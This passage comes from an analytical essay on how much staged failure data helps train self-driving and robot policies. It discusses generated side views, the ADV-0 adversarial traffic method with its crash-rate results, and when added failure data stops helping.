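| Ordinary and rare, generated side views | 0.0 | 0.748 |
| As above, plus Waymo recordings with generated side views | 5.6 | 0.748 |

Most of the reduction came from ordinary driving. The further drop from 11.1% to zero probably rests on two collisions, because the percentages fit 18 runs, or 17 for the untrained model, rather than the 106 implied by the paper's description of 53 events with two runs each. If the rare scenes had made no difference, both collisions would fall in the group without them by chance about a quarter of the time. Even with no collisions in 18 runs, the true rate could still be about 15%. The similar driving scores in the third and fourth rows support a narrower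 conclusion, that generated side views can be nearly as useful for training as real ones.

There is better evidence for generated danger in *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), which introduces a training method called ADV-0. It begins with real traffic recordings in a simulator, where a traffic model proposes several possible paths for another vehicle. ADV-0 estimates how much reward the learner would earn against each one and picks path $k$ with probability

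$$P(k)\propto e^{-\hat{J}_k/\tau},$$

where $\hat{J}_k$ is the learner's estimated reward. Paths that cause the learner more trouble are therefore more likely. The traffic model also trains to propose such paths more often, with a penalty for departing too far from normal driving. As the learner overcomes one weakness, the traffic model moves on to another, which partly counteracts the shortage of failures that progress creates.

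Policies trained with ADV-0 crashed in an average of 24.0% of tests across six reinforcement learning algorithms and five kinds of simulated traffic, compared with 32.0% for policies trained on unaltered recordings. In unaltered traffic, the rate fell from 20.9% to 15.9%, so the benefit extended beyond artificial attacks. The method also reduced the crash rate of PlanTF, a planner trained on recorded driving, from 35.7% to 26.3%. In dangerous scenes selected from real logs, the near-miss rate fell from about 90% to 63% when the other vehicles could react.

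These improvements are consistent across several tests, but the remaining crash rates are very high and every test was in simulation. The learner itself also crashes during training, and although ADV-0 makes those crashes harmless, it still depends on them.

### When more failure data stops helping

Few experiments vary the amount of failure data while keeping everything else the same. When CrossSafe added robots, for example, it also added recordings. In Recovery RL's Object Extraction task, results became clearly worse only with fewer than 1,000 recorded transitions, or about 18 violations. The full set had 363 violations. If each set prevented 15 failures for every robot that received it, the small set would prevent more failures than it contains once two robots had used it, and the full set once 25 had.

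Such a result can hide gaps, because performance on common failures can level off before the data include the rare ones. The rule of three also implies that engineers need about 300 failures to have a 95% chance of recording at least one example of a type that makes up 1% of failures. With 18 failures, the chance is only 17%. A small dataset may be enough when every failure is a toppled block, but not when a delivery robot can fall down stairs, hit a bus or drive through glass. OSIL's safety declines gradually as the number of bad episodes falls, which is consistent with this.

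More data also stops helping when it covers the wrong situations. Adding Waymo recordings to OpenLongTail's training set improved scores with cyclists, uncommon vehicles and work zones, but lowered them at complex junctions. The original rare scenes included 671 examples in which cones or closures changed the usual path and 62 in which a person directed traffic. The Waymo recordings had 52 of the first kind and none of the second. The collision rate also rose, but probably by only one collision, which means little. The junction score fell by about 0.05 with both real and generated side views, so the generated images are less likely to have caused the decline.

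Making the failures more severe also helps only up to a point. When ADV-0 almost always chose the worst available path, its policies performed worse than when it allowed some variety, probably because the attacks overwhelmed the learner early in training. When the choice was nearly random, there was too little danger to learn from.

When failures cause real harm, the number worth staging also depends on how many agents will use the data. Suppose the first 18 staged failures reduce each receiving robot's failures from 20 to 6, and another 345 reduce them from 6 to 5. If all failures are equally harmful, the second batch of 345 is worth staging for a fleet of 1,000 robots, where it prevents 1,000 failures, but not for a fleet of ten, where it prevents only ten.
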